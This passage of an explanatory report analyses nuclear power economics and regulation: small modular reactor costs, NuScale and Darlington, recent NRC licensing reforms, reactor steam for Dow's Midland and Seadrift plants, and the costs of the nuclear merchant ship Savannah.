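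Some governments shut down working reactors, whose construction costs no longer mattered. Heninger calls nuclear power a "resisted technological temptation" in such countries, meaning that they rejected a technology from which they could have gained a good deal.

In Germany, protests against a planned plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government later reversed the decision. Reactors were supplying about a fifth of German electricity when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. After mass protests, Merkel set a 2022 deadline for closing Germany's reactors. The last ones closed in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing the first half of the fleet added $1.6 billion a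 year in operating expenses and led to about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution, since coal plants made up some of the lost output.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and all four of the country's plants had closed by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the idea in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The 1987 vote affected petroleum use more than anything Germany did, because Italy still made close to half its electricity from oil in 1990. Its utilities eventually replaced most of that oil with natural gas.

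## Small reactors and faster licensing since 2020

If regulation was the main reason American reactors became slow and expensive to build, loosening it should speed construction. Congress, the White House and the NRC have been testing that idea since 2024. Over the same period, reactor companies have tried a different remedy by building smaller reactors. Most applicants for the faster licences are selling small reactors, so it will be hard to separate the effects of looser regulation from those of smaller size.

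### The economics of building small

A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a quarter as much as one of the new Vogtle units. "Modular" means a factory makes large parts of the plant and crews assemble them on site. Supporters expect steady factory orders to prevent the idle hours that were common on American reactor sites. Small units also put less money at risk and suit customers who could not use a gigawatt, such as the chemical works that X-energy and Dow plan to supply. Microreactors, the smallest kind, could replace diesel generators at mines and military bases, one of the few ways a reactor could displace oil directly.

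Building a reactor faster saves interest, but this lowers the total cost only modestly. In the earlier example, a reactor with an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt cost $5,813 after six years of construction at a 6 percent return. Building it in three years would lower that to $5,306, a saving of 9 percent. At a 10 percent return, the saving would be 14 percent.

Against this, a small reactor loses economies of scale. A vessel with twice the volume needs less than twice the steel, and a small plant needs a control room and guards just as a large one does. Engineers often estimate the cost C of a plant of size S from that of a similar plant of size S0:

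C = C0 × (S/S0)^n

A common rule of thumb for industrial plants puts n at about 0.6. Cost per kilowatt then changes by a factor of (S/S0)^(n−1). For a 300-megawatt reactor compared with a 1,200-megawatt one, this is (1/4)^(−0.4), or 1.74, so the first small reactor costs 74 percent more per kilowatt. If x is the number of units built and a is the exponent in the learning formula, small reactors catch up when

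1.74 × x^(−a) = 1, so x = 1.74^(1/a)

| Learning rate | Units needed if n = 0.6 | Units needed if n = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,800 | 43 |
| 10% | 39 | 7 |
| 15% | 11 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 3 |

Somebody has to pay the extra cost in the meantime. With n at 0.6 and a 10 percent learning rate, the first 39 units would cost on average 16 percent more than the same capacity in large reactors. If large reactors cost $5,000 per kilowatt, the extra cost comes to about $9 billion.

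The table also assumes that large reactors never get cheaper. If their learning rate were just 5 percent and the industry built equal capacity of each kind, it would have to build about 330 small reactors before they matched large ones on cost. That is roughly 100 gigawatts, about the capacity of the American nuclear fleet.

Advocates of small reactors can fairly object that nuclear power has not shown the economies of scale the formula predicts. France's larger reactors cost more per kilowatt than its earlier, smaller ones, partly because they were more complicated. If simplicity matters that much, small reactors could cost only slightly more per kilowatt than large ones. But American reactors had a negative learning rate, meaning that costs rose as more were built. A learning rate of 10 or 15 percent therefore rests on the hope that building reactors in factories will lower costs with experience,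 which building them on site did not.

### NuScale's project for Utah utilities

The first serious American attempt was a plant that NuScale, an Oregon company, designed for a Utah-based group of small public utilities. The utilities planned to build it at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research site. NuScale's reactor is a small pressurized-water unit that sits in a pool, and several units share one building.

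The plan originally called for twelve modules of 50 megawatts each. NuScale raised the output to 60 and then 77 megawatts per module to spread the fixed costs over more electricity. Some towns withdrew, and the group cut the plant to six modules, or 462 megawatts. In January 2023, the group raised its target price from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The new price assumed about $30 per megawatt-hour in federal subsidies. The plant's estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt, which is more than Vogtle's final cost per kilowatt.

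NuScale and the utilities blamed inflation and higher interest rates. The price of carbon steel piping, for instance, had roughly doubled in two years. The utilities needed buyers for 80 percent of the output but had found them for only about a quarter, and they cancelled the project in November 2023.

Regulation did slow NuScale and add to its costs. The company applied for certification of its 50-megawatt design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million on the application. By then it wanted to sell the 77-megawatt version, which needed another review and won approval only in May 2025. A faster regulator might have let the utilities order equipment before prices rose. But the towns left because they could buy electricity elsewhere for less than $89 a megawatt-hour, so a licence would not have kept them.

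### Darlington

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a utility owned by the province, is building the G7's first small modular reactor at Darlington, east of Toronto. It chose the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. The company based it on a larger design that the NRC had certified but nobody had built.

Canada's nuclear regulator licensed construction of Ontario Power Generation's (OPG) first small modular reactor in April 2025, and a month later Ontario approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for four units, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). OPG expected to finish the first in October 2030 for C$7.7 billion, including C$1.6 billion for systems that all four would share.

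Even without an overrun, the budget came to about US$12,500 per kilowatt, four-fifths of what Vogtle cost. Excluding shared systems, the first reactor was budgeted at C$6.1 billion and the other three at an average of C$4.4 billion each. That implies a learning rate (the fall in unit cost with each doubling of the number built) of nearly 20 percent, far above any in the American record.

On November 10, 2026, OPG announced that the first unit would be late and over budget. OPG's lawyer told the Ontario Energy Board the same in a letter, according to *Darlington small modular reactor faces delay and cost overruns, prompting OPG assessment* (McClearn, 2026). The utility expects to have new figures by mid-2027, so nobody outside the project yet knows how large the overrun is.

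OPG attributed the trouble to GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering, which had disrupted construction and suppliers. The manufacturer replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. *Ontario's SMR Is Late And Over Budget* (Barnard, 2026) mainly criticizes OPG for starting to build before the design was mature enough to support a reliable schedule.

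Keefer (2026) explains in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* that this does so much damage because a late change to an earthquake calculation can alter the supports, pipe routes and equipment layout. Crews must then either wait for new drawings or risk tearing out finished work. Keefer adds that experienced engineers have left the manufacturer for start-ups, and that those who remain must also serve new customers. The departures are public knowledge, but Keefer is inferring their effect on Darlington.

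OPG did not list the regulator among the causes. The utility also seems capable of managing nuclear work. In March 2026 it finished refurbishing the four older reactors at Darlington ahead of schedule and below their C$12.8 billion budget, according to Ontario Power Generation (2026). But its crews had known that design for decades and were replacing parts of it, whereas the new reactor is the first of its kind and its design is still unfinished.

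### The American licensing reforms

In the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The law also cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and called for quicker reviews at existing nuclear sites.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went much further. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and told the NRC to reconsider the assumption about low radiation doses that Devanney criticizes. The agency also had 18 months to revise its regulations as a whole. Its main actions since then are these:

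| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Repeals procedural rules that the agency considered redundant | Final |
| April 2026 | Makes the hearings required for new reactors more flexible | Final |
| May 2026 | Creates a separate licensing route for microreactors | Proposed |
| July 2026 | Rewrites much of reactor licensing in a 553-page package | Proposed |
| September 2026 | Overhauls rules for licensing and overseeing reactors | Proposed |
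| October 2026 | Lets applicants reuse government test data | Final |
| October 2026 | Sets deadlines for hearings that opponents request | Final |
| November 2026 | Narrows the work of the safety advisory committee | Due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC withdraws it |

The final rules change much less than the proposals could. The first removes a "discrete number" of procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The second, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), also concerns procedure. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the July package of proposals as perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The September proposal covers oversight as well as licensing, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul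 Of Reactor Regs*. By late October, a month before the order's deadline, the NRC had finalized neither proposal.

The rule on test data lets a company cite an earlier authorization from the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its design is safe. The rule's text, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, requires the company to explain how that evidence meets the NRC's standards and to account for any differences in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement, describes the rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

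The hearing rule probably saves more time. When local residents or an advocacy group challenged an application, the NRC used to finish its technical review before holding a hearing, which could add years. Hearings will now begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection as worth considering. The agency aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

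The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the NRC independently. Under the November rule, it would focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" safety questions and stop reviewing routine licence renewals. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, presents this as removing a bottleneck for 85 renewals. But by the agency estimates it cites, the change would save only 87.5 hours of review (about two weeks of one person's work) and $23,000 in travel for each renewal. The time spent waiting for the committee to meet may matter more.

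### Does a faster review weaken safety?

Critics argue that a fixed deadline pressures reviewers to approve a design before they understand it, and that this is most dangerous with new designs because nobody has experience running them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, made this complaint about TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, objecting that the NRC's staff finished reviewing its construction permit early and left important safety questions for the later operating licence. Critics also doubt the agency's independence because Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

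Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replies that the agency has kept its standards and is spending its experts' time where it does the most good. The advisory committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the narrower role, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Reformers also point out that delay harms people, because coal plants keep polluting the air while reactors wait for approval.

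The reply is convincing for some of the changes. Holding a hearing during the technical review instead of after it removes no safeguard, and the data rule still requires applicants to meet every NRC standard. The reply is less convincing for the change to the advisory committee, which would no longer examine emergency planning outside the plant, physical security or routine radiation protection. NRC staff would still review these subjects, but without that independent check. And if the agency relaxes its radiation limits, as the order invites it to, it will be changing its safety standards as well as speeding up licensing.

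Several years without an accident would not show that faster licensing is safe, because serious accidents are rare even under poor regulation. The industry has its own reason for caution, since voters and regulators punished plants that had nothing to do with the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

### The Energy Department's pilot reactors

The Department of Energy can authorize test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. In May 2025 Trump told it to approve at least three, with the goal of bringing them to criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026.

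Three companies, Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy, reached that point in June. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that the administration had met its goal. Aalo Atomics followed early on July 4, eight months after breaking ground, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said that physics had never been the hardest problem and that the country "simply forgot how to build".

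This is the best evidence so far that regulation had been delaying some reactor work. Under the NRC's usual procedures, a company could easily have spent eight months just preparing its application. But the department described the Antares, Valar and Aalo runs as "zero-power" demonstrations, in which a reactor produces so little heat that it hardly needs cooling. Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in much the same way in Chicago in 1942. Such a test confirms the calculations for the fuel and core, but it provides little information about pumps, heat exchangers, turbines or years of continuous operation, which determine the cost of electricity.

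For now, it also limits what these companies can gain from the new data rule, because they will mostly need results from tests at higher power to show the NRC that a reactor can remove its heat safely. Critics will also ask how thorough the department's approvals were. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety requirements for the pilot reactors without public notice and cut hundreds of pages.

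### AI-written licence documents

NuScale's certification application ran to about 12,000 pages, and AI might be able to write such documents faster. Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft began working on this in July 2025, with a system that assembles engineering and safety reports from existing material for people to check.

In the most specific result, software from the start-up Everstar converted a government safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft in the NRC's format in about one day. The Energy Department said a team would normally need four to six weeks. Microsoft has also reported that its software cut the time Aalo spends on permitting by 92 percent, but Microsoft sells that software.

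Neither figure measures how much sooner a company received a licence. The Everstar demonstration reformatted an analysis that engineers had already done, for a reactor that nobody was trying to build. Checking can also use up the time saved on drafting, because an error in a safety case may delay a project by months if a reviewer finds it late. Cheaper paperwork would still help a small company that cannot spend $500 million on an application. At Darlington, however, the engineering is unfinished, so AI that helped engineers complete and check detailed designs would help much more than AI that fills in licence forms.

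### Licensing time and construction time

The table compares how long some recent projects spent on their main application with how long construction took or should take.

| Project | Application to approval | Approval to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, Georgia | 47 months | 137 months |
| Darlington 1, Ontario | 30 months | 66 months planned, now longer |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 24 months | About 5 years planned |
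| Clinch River 1, Tennessee | 16 months | No decision yet to build |

If the NRC had approved Vogtle within the 18 months that Executive Order 14300 now allows, the project would have taken 155 months instead of 184, or 16 percent less time. Costs would have fallen by a smaller percentage, because during licensing the owners had not yet borrowed most of what they would spend. Faster licensing would matter more for a small reactor if companies could build one in three years.

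These figures leave out part of the regulatory burden. The Wyoming and Tennessee projects have only construction permits and still need operating licences. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had also spent 2016 to 2019 getting the Clinch River site approved. Rules also add work during construction, as the earlier evidence on containment buildings showed. Some investors may never apply because they fear a long review. The NRC's new rules, known as Part 53, adapt licensing to reactors of any type. Gayed notes that the NRC has received no applications under them so far, although companies have had little time to prepare any.

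So far, slow licensing does not appear to be the main barrier to small commercial reactors. NuScale lost its customers over price, and Darlington fell behind schedule after receiving its licence. The effect of rules on construction itself remains largely untested, because the broadest American changes are still proposals and nobody has built a power reactor under them. Clinch River should provide a better test. It will use the same design as Darlington, and Keefer reports that the utility aims to begin construction with more than 95 percent of the design complete. If the project still runs late, it will be hard to blame a slow permit or unfinished drawings.

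## Reactor heat for chemical plants

A nuclear power station turns about a third of its reactor's heat into electricity and releases the rest into the air or nearby water. A chemical plant can use heat directly, usually as steam, to separate liquids and keep reactions at the right temperature. Selling steam is therefore an efficient way to use a reactor. A reactor at Gösgen in Switzerland has supplied steam to a cardboard factory since 1979.

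Steam loses heat and pressure in long pipes, so the reactor has to be fairly close to the plant that uses the steam. Dow, the American chemical company, has twice planned to run a large complex using steam from a nearby reactor, first in its home town of Midland, Michigan, and now at Seadrift, Texas.

### Reactor temperatures and process temperatures

The water in a pressurized-water reactor reaches about 325°C at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. Designers cannot make it much hotter, because above 374°C water does not stay liquid at any pressure. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium as its coolant, which does not boil, and its graphite and ceramic core can withstand much higher temperatures. The table gives approximate figures, including the two grades of steam that Dow ordered for Midland. The Xe-100 is the gas-cooled reactor planned for Seadrift.

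| Heat source or use | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Midland's low-pressure steam | 190°C |
| Midland's high-pressure steam | 255°C |
| Steam from a pressurized-water reactor | 270–290°C |
| Steam from an Xe-100 | 565°C |
| Helium leaving an Xe-100 core | 750°C |
| Hydrocarbons inside a steam cracker | 750–875°C |

A water-cooled reactor can supply much of the steam that a chemical plant needs, but neither it nor the gas-cooled Xe-100 is hot enough to heat a steam cracker. A steam cracker is the furnace that breaks ethane or naphtha into ethylene, the main ingredient of polyethylene. A reactor could power an electric cracker instead, and BASF, SABIC and Linde started up a demonstration electric furnace in Germany in 2024. But an Xe-100 uses 2.5 units of heat to make one unit of electricity, so heat from its electricity would cost about 2.5 times as much as heat from its steam.

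A reactor also cannot supply the carbon in the product. Polyethylene is 86 percent carbon by weight, and all of that carbon comes from the feedstock. A plant that got all its heat from a reactor would still need as much ethane or naphtha as before. In the United States, reactor steam would mostly replace natural gas burned in boilers, so even a successful project at Seadrift would displace very little petroleum.

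### Midland, 1967–1984

In December 1967, Dow agreed to sell land for a nuclear plant to Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, and to buy steam and electricity from it. Dow's first contract allowed for up to 4.05 million pounds of steam an hour (about 1,840 tonnes), according to a 1979 legal brief by the utility. Consumers chose the site, and decided to build two reactors instead of one, because it planned to supply Dow, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consumers Power Company (Midland Plant, Units 1 & 2)* (1978).

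The estimates below come from the utility, the NRC and *Michigan's Energy Future* (Faverman and Smith, 1984), a memo by two consultants in the state capital.

| Year of estimate | Cost of both units | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $349 million | 1975 |
| 1975 | $1.4 billion | 1981 and 1982 |
| 1978 | $1.67 billion | 1981 and 1982 |
| 1980 | $3.1 billion | Ready for fuel in 1984 |
| 1983 | $4.43 billion | 1985 for the first unit |
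| 1984 | More than $6 billion | End of 1986 for the first unit |

Consumers applied for its permits in January 1969 and received them in December 1972, although a special exemption let it start building in 1970. Local opponents went to court, and in July 1976 a federal appeals court sent the permits back to the NRC because the agency had not considered whether saving energy could make the plant unnecessary, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Aeschliman v. NRC* (1976). The judges also wanted to know whether Dow still needed the steam. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ruling in April 1978.

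The lawsuit never stopped construction, because the NRC left the permits in force. But it added to the doubts of Dow, which was already losing patience. When Consumers struggled to raise money in 1974, Dow had declined to buy its stock. In November 1975 Joseph Temple, who ran Dow's Michigan division, said publicly that Dow was no longer confident that nuclear steam would give Midland an advantage over its other plants. In September 1976 he told Consumers that the project would probably not benefit Dow at all.

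Dow stayed in the project partly because it feared being sued. One of its lawyers noted that the utility's general counsel had threatened to claim the cost of the whole project from Dow if its testimony led regulators to cancel the permits. The utility, Consumers Power Company, denied putting improper pressure on Dow but accepted in its brief that the prospect of a lawsuit was a significant factor in Dow's decision. The companies signed new contracts in June 1978.

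A month later, workers found that the building for the emergency diesel generators was sinking more than expected. *Proposed Finding of Facts and Conclusions of Law*, a filing in the later licensing case, reports that tests showed the soil beneath it was much less compact than the builders had measured when they laid it. The building sank unevenly and its walls cracked. In December 1979 the NRC ordered changes to the construction permits because of the soil work, and crews later had to dig beneath finished buildings to support them.

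Midland's cost had already risen almost fivefold by then. Neither the soil nor the Three Mile Island accident can explain that increase, though general inflation accounts for some of it, since American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1967 and 1978. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission report attributed the next increase, to $3.1 billion, mainly to the accident and high interest rates. Regulation therefore contributed to Midland's troubles, but the builders were responsible for the poorly compacted soil.

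In July 1983 Dow cancelled its contract and sued. It accused Consumers of hiding soil problems and of inventing a schedule that showed completion before December 1984. *Review of Dow Chemical Company's Termination and Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (Pawlik, 1983), an NRC memo, found that only the schedule allegation was new. It advised against investigating because that allegation raised no obvious safety concern.

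Consumers stopped work on July 16, 1984, after failing to agree with state officials and customers on higher electricity rates. The plant was 85 percent complete and had cost $3.6 billion, according to The Michigan Daily (1984). An estimated $500 million more would have finished one reactor, but the utility's estimates had been wrong for years. The steam customer had also left, and Michigan's two big utilities already had more spare capacity than they needed. The chairman of Consumers said reviving the project was physically possible but not "economically feasible".

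### The conversion to natural gas

Consumers then found partners, including Dow, to turn the site into a gas-fired plant that would make both electricity and steam. The utility calculated that it could reuse $1.5 billion of what it had built and that the conversion would cost another $560 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Midwest utility rising from A-plant mire*. The contractor Fluor finished the conversion in 1991. The plant had 12 gas turbines, each with a boiler that made steam from the turbine's exhaust heat.

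The new plant could generate 1,560 megawatts and send Dow 1.35 million pounds of steam an hour. Dow had waited more than 15 years for nuclear steam before it cancelled its contract, but converting the plant to gas took about five years. Consumers asked to recover more than $2 billion of its nuclear spending from customers, and state regulators allowed $760 million, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Midland Nuclear Project Cost Upheld* (1995).

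### The Next Generation Nuclear Plant

Congress revived the idea of industrial reactor heat in 2005, when it told the Department of Energy to build a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in Idaho by 2021. The department called it the Next Generation Nuclear Plant and expected private companies to pay half the cost. Dow joined an industry group that supported the project, but the companies and the government could not agree on who would pay for what, and when. In 2011 the department decided not to proceed to detailed design and construction.

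By then shale drilling had made natural gas, the competing fuel, much cheaper. Its average American price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. The department kept working on the reactor's fuel, and X-energy now plans to use the same type of fuel in Texas.

### Long Mott

On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a Dow subsidiary, Long Mott Energy, a construction permit for the Long Mott Generating Station at Dow's Seadrift complex, which makes more than 4 billion pounds of materials a year. The plant would have four Xe-100 reactors, designed by X-energy. Each could produce 80 megawatts of electricity or 200 megawatts of heat, according to the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026).

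The Xe-100 is a pebble-bed reactor. Its core holds about 220,000 graphite balls, each a little smaller than a tennis ball and filled with thousands of coated uranium particles. Helium flows between the balls, picks up their heat and carries it to a steam generator. Operators can add and remove balls while the reactor runs, which suits a factory that needs steam all year.

The coating on each particle is meant to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy therefore expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional American reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The smaller zone makes it much easier to put a reactor beside a large workforce. But the fuel has to work as designed, because the plant relies on the coatings for much of the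 protection that a thick containment building gives at other reactors.

The permit came about 19 months after Dow applied in March 2025, which shows that the NRC's new deadlines can work, but the project is still running late. When Dow chose Seadrift in May 2023, it expected to begin construction in 2026 and finish by the end of the decade, according to the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. Dow now expects to begin construction later this decade at the earliest, with start-up early in the next.

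Dow has not committed to building the plant either. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant would still need a separate operating licence. Waiting gives X-energy time to finish its design and line up suppliers, whereas Ontario Power Generation did not wait long enough at Darlington.

Long Mott is one of two full-scale projects in the federal Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, and the government has offered X-energy up to about $1.2 billion. The fuel also depends on federal help. It needs uranium with a higher share of the fissile isotope than ordinary reactors use, and for years Russia was the only commercial supplier. In September 2026, X-energy finished the outer structure of a factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will turn enriched uranium into fuel pebbles. Other companies must still enrich enough uranium to supply it.

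### Reactor steam in Lianyungang

Since June 2024, the Tianwan nuclear plant on China's east coast has sent steam through a pipeline about 23 kilometres long to a petrochemical base at Lianyungang. The planned supply is 4.8 million tonnes of steam a year, which should save around 400,000 tonnes of coal annually. The steam comes from two ordinary pressurized-water reactors that were already making electricity, so the operator had to add only heat exchangers, water treatment and pipes, and did not have to finance a new reactor.

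A more ambitious plant, Xuwei, won government approval in August 2024. It combines two large water-cooled reactors with one gas-cooled reactor, and should supply 32.5 million tonnes of steam a year. The water-cooled reactors will boil the water, and the gas-cooled one will then heat the steam to temperatures they cannot reach. This makes sensible use of an expensive high-temperature reactor, because boiling the water takes most of the heat but does not require high temperatures.

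### Reactor heat against American gas

An Xe-100 uses 2.5 units of heat to make each unit of electricity, so its heat should cost about 40 percent as much as its electricity. In the earlier calculations, which assumed a 6 percent return, nuclear electricity cost $74 per megawatt-hour from a reactor costing $5,000 per kilowatt and $123 from one costing $10,000. Dividing by 2.5 gives $30 and $49 per megawatt-hour of heat.

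For a gas boiler, let p be the price of gas per million British thermal units, which contain 0.293 megawatt-hours of energy. If the boiler turns 85 percent of that into steam, and the boiler itself adds about $3 per megawatt-hour, then

cost of steam = p / (0.293 × 0.85) + 3, or about 4p + 3

Natural gas in the United States has mostly sold for between $2 and $5 since 2023. When gas costs $4, steam made from it costs $19 per megawatt-hour. Making that much steam releases about 0.21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $100 a tonne would add $21 to the cost.

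| Construction cost per kilowatt of electric capacity | Required return | Cost of reactor heat per megawatt-hour | Gas price at which costs are equal | Or carbon price per tonne, with gas at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 6% | $30 | $6.75 | $50 |
| $10,000 | 6% | $49 | $11.50 | $140 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $77 | $18.50 | $270 |

Even $10,000 per kilowatt may be optimistic for a first-of-a-kind plant, since Darlington's budget was about $12,500 before its overrun. The special fuel will probably also cost more than the table assumes, but a plant that sold only steam would save the cost of turbines. Spending all $1.2 billion of federal money on construction would lower the middle figure from $49 to about $35, which is still nearly twice the cost of steam from gas.

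In Europe, though, reactor heat could be cheaper than heat from gas. A factory there that paid $11 for gas and $80 a tonne for its carbon emissions would spend about $64 per megawatt-hour on steam. Reactor heat would cost $49 per megawatt-hour if a company could build the reactor for $10,000 per kilowatt.

Dow does have a reason to act at Seadrift. Its power and steam equipment there is nearing the end of its life, so the reactors would compete with new gas equipment rather than old boilers that Dow has already paid for. But new gas boilers are cheap, and the $3 in the formula already accounts for their cost.

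### Factory plans and reactor schedules

A chemical company usually wants a new plant to start within three or four years and to repay its cost within ten or so. If Long Mott starts up in the early 2030s, at least eight years will have passed since Dow and X-energy signed their agreement. The reactors should run for 60 years, but most of that time is worth little to a company that requires a high return. The first 20 years account for 90 percent of the present value of a steady 60-year income at a 12 percent discount rate, but only 54 percent at 3 percent. A state-owned company that accepts the lower rate therefore has much more reason to value a long-lived plant.

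A factory's needs can also change while it waits for a reactor. In its 1974 contract with Consumers, Dow cut its maximum steam order from 4.05 million pounds an hour to 2.8 million. The gas plant that finally supplied Dow was designed to deliver a third of the original amount. Chemical markets are no steadier now, and in 2025 Dow delayed a large new ethylene complex in Alberta because demand was weak.

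At Midland, the two companies tried to solve this problem by letting a utility own the reactors. Dow didn't have to pay for the overruns directly, but it depended on a schedule it did not control, and Consumers depended on one large steam customer. At Seadrift, a Dow subsidiary would own the plant, so Dow would control the schedule but bear more of the construction risk. If the factory later needed less steam, the reactors could make more electricity for the Texas grid. But wholesale power there has averaged well under $60 per megawatt-hour in recent years, less than half of the $123 the electricity might cost to make.

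## Nuclear-powered merchant ships

A reactor on a ship directly replaces fuel oil, whereas a reactor at a chemical plant replaces little petroleum directly. The American submarine Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, and around 160 vessels use reactors today, nearly all of them warships. But only four nuclear merchant ships have ever gone to sea, and governments paid for all of them.

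| Ship | Country | First sailed on nuclear power | Reactor heat, megawatts | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | United States | 1962 | 74 | General cargo, 60 passengers |
| Otto Hahn | West Germany | 1968 | 38 | Ore |
| Mutsu | Japan | 1974 | 36 | None commercially |
| Sevmorput | Soviet Union | 1988 | 135 | Barges and containers |

### The Savannah

President Eisenhower proposed the Savannah in 1955 as part of Atoms for Peace, his programme to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology. The Maritime Administration (MARAD), the federal agency that owned the ship, lists its main purposes as demonstrating peaceful uses of atomic power, showing that nuclear merchant ships were feasible, and preparing the way for more of them, but does not include profit among them. The ship cost $46.9 million, including $28.3 million for the reactor and its fuel. It had a swimming pool and a yacht-like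 shape, which the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power at sea* calls inappropriate for a ship meant to earn money from cargo.

In 1963 a pay dispute stopped the ship. The engineers had trained to run a reactor and received extra pay for it. The deck officers, who by custom earned more than engineers, demanded a rise to restore the difference. An arbitrator sided with them, and the engineers shut down the reactor. The government then replaced the operating company and had to train a new crew, which took most of a year. The new operator paid $1 a year for the ship, and the government covered most of its losses.

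The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the ship's accounts in *Costs Of Operating The Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*. The table averages the GAO's figures for the first three years of commercial service, starting in August 1965.

| Item | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Running the ship and handling cargo | 3.27 |
| Revenue | −2.57 |
| Operator's overhead and fee | 0.35 |
| Nuclear servicing yard in Texas | 1.16 |
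| Nuclear staff on shore | 0.41 |
| Nuclear training for the crew | 0.30 |
| Net cost to the government | 2.92 |

The Savannah received about $2 million a year more in subsidy than comparable oil-fired ships on the same route. Its crew was larger, 67 people against 46 to 55, but the last three costs in the table account for nearly all of the difference. Officials interviewed by GAO said the servicing yard could easily have looked after ten nuclear ships, but it had only one. These cost figures leave out the Savannah's nuclear fuel and construction, so they understate its full cost.

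The government ended the service in 1970 and formally retired the ship in January 1972, 21 months before the Arab oil embargo.

### The break-even oil price

Supporters of nuclear shipping often say the government gave up too soon, because fuel oil rose from about $20 a ton in 1972 to about $80 in 1974. *Why Did The NS Savannah Fail?*, a pro-nuclear blog post from Atomic Insights, gives a figure that helps test this claim. It puts the fuel use of an oil-fired ship with a 20,000-horsepower engine, about the Savannah's power, at roughly 120 tons a day. The Savannah covered about 80,000 miles a year, which takes 159 days at its design speed of 21 knots. An oil-fired ship would have burned about 19,000 tons a year on the same voyages.

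The break-even price of a ton of oil is then

P = 20 + 4 + (X + K) / T

T is the oil burned in a year, and X is the $2 million gap. The 20 is the rough price of a ton of oil in dollars, which the gap already allows for because owners of oil-fired ships bought their fuel out of revenue. The 4 is the cost in dollars of the nuclear fuel that replaces a ton of oil, based on a sales pitch for nuclear ships in Maritime Reporter (1973) that put nuclear fuel at a fifth of the cost of oil. K is the yearly cost of repaying the reactor. If the reactor cost $25 million more than oil-fired engines, repaying the difference over 25 years at a 6 percent return would take about $2 million a year.

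| Case | Break-even price per ton, reactor already paid for | Break-even price per ton, including the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, 159 days at sea | $129 | $232 |
| One ship, 250 days at sea | $91 | $156 |
| Ten ships sharing the yard and shore staff, 159 days | $55 | $157 |
| Ten ships sharing the yard and shore staff, 250 days | $44 | $109 |

These prices are in late-1960s dollars, in which the 1974 price of $80 was worth about $54. That would roughly have covered the running costs of a fleet of ten, but not those of a single ship or the cost of new reactors. Retiring the Savannah still looks like the right commercial decision, unless the government had been ready to build several more.

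The sales pitch was for a much bigger ship, with 120,000 horsepower. Its reactor would add $19 million to the purchase price and $17 million to operating costs over 20 years, but save $80 million on fuel. On those figures, the extra investment would earn about 16 percent a year. However, the Savannah's reactor had cost more than $19 million and produced only a sixth of the power. If the new reactor cost twice as much as advertised, as reactors on land often did, the return would fall to about 5 percent.

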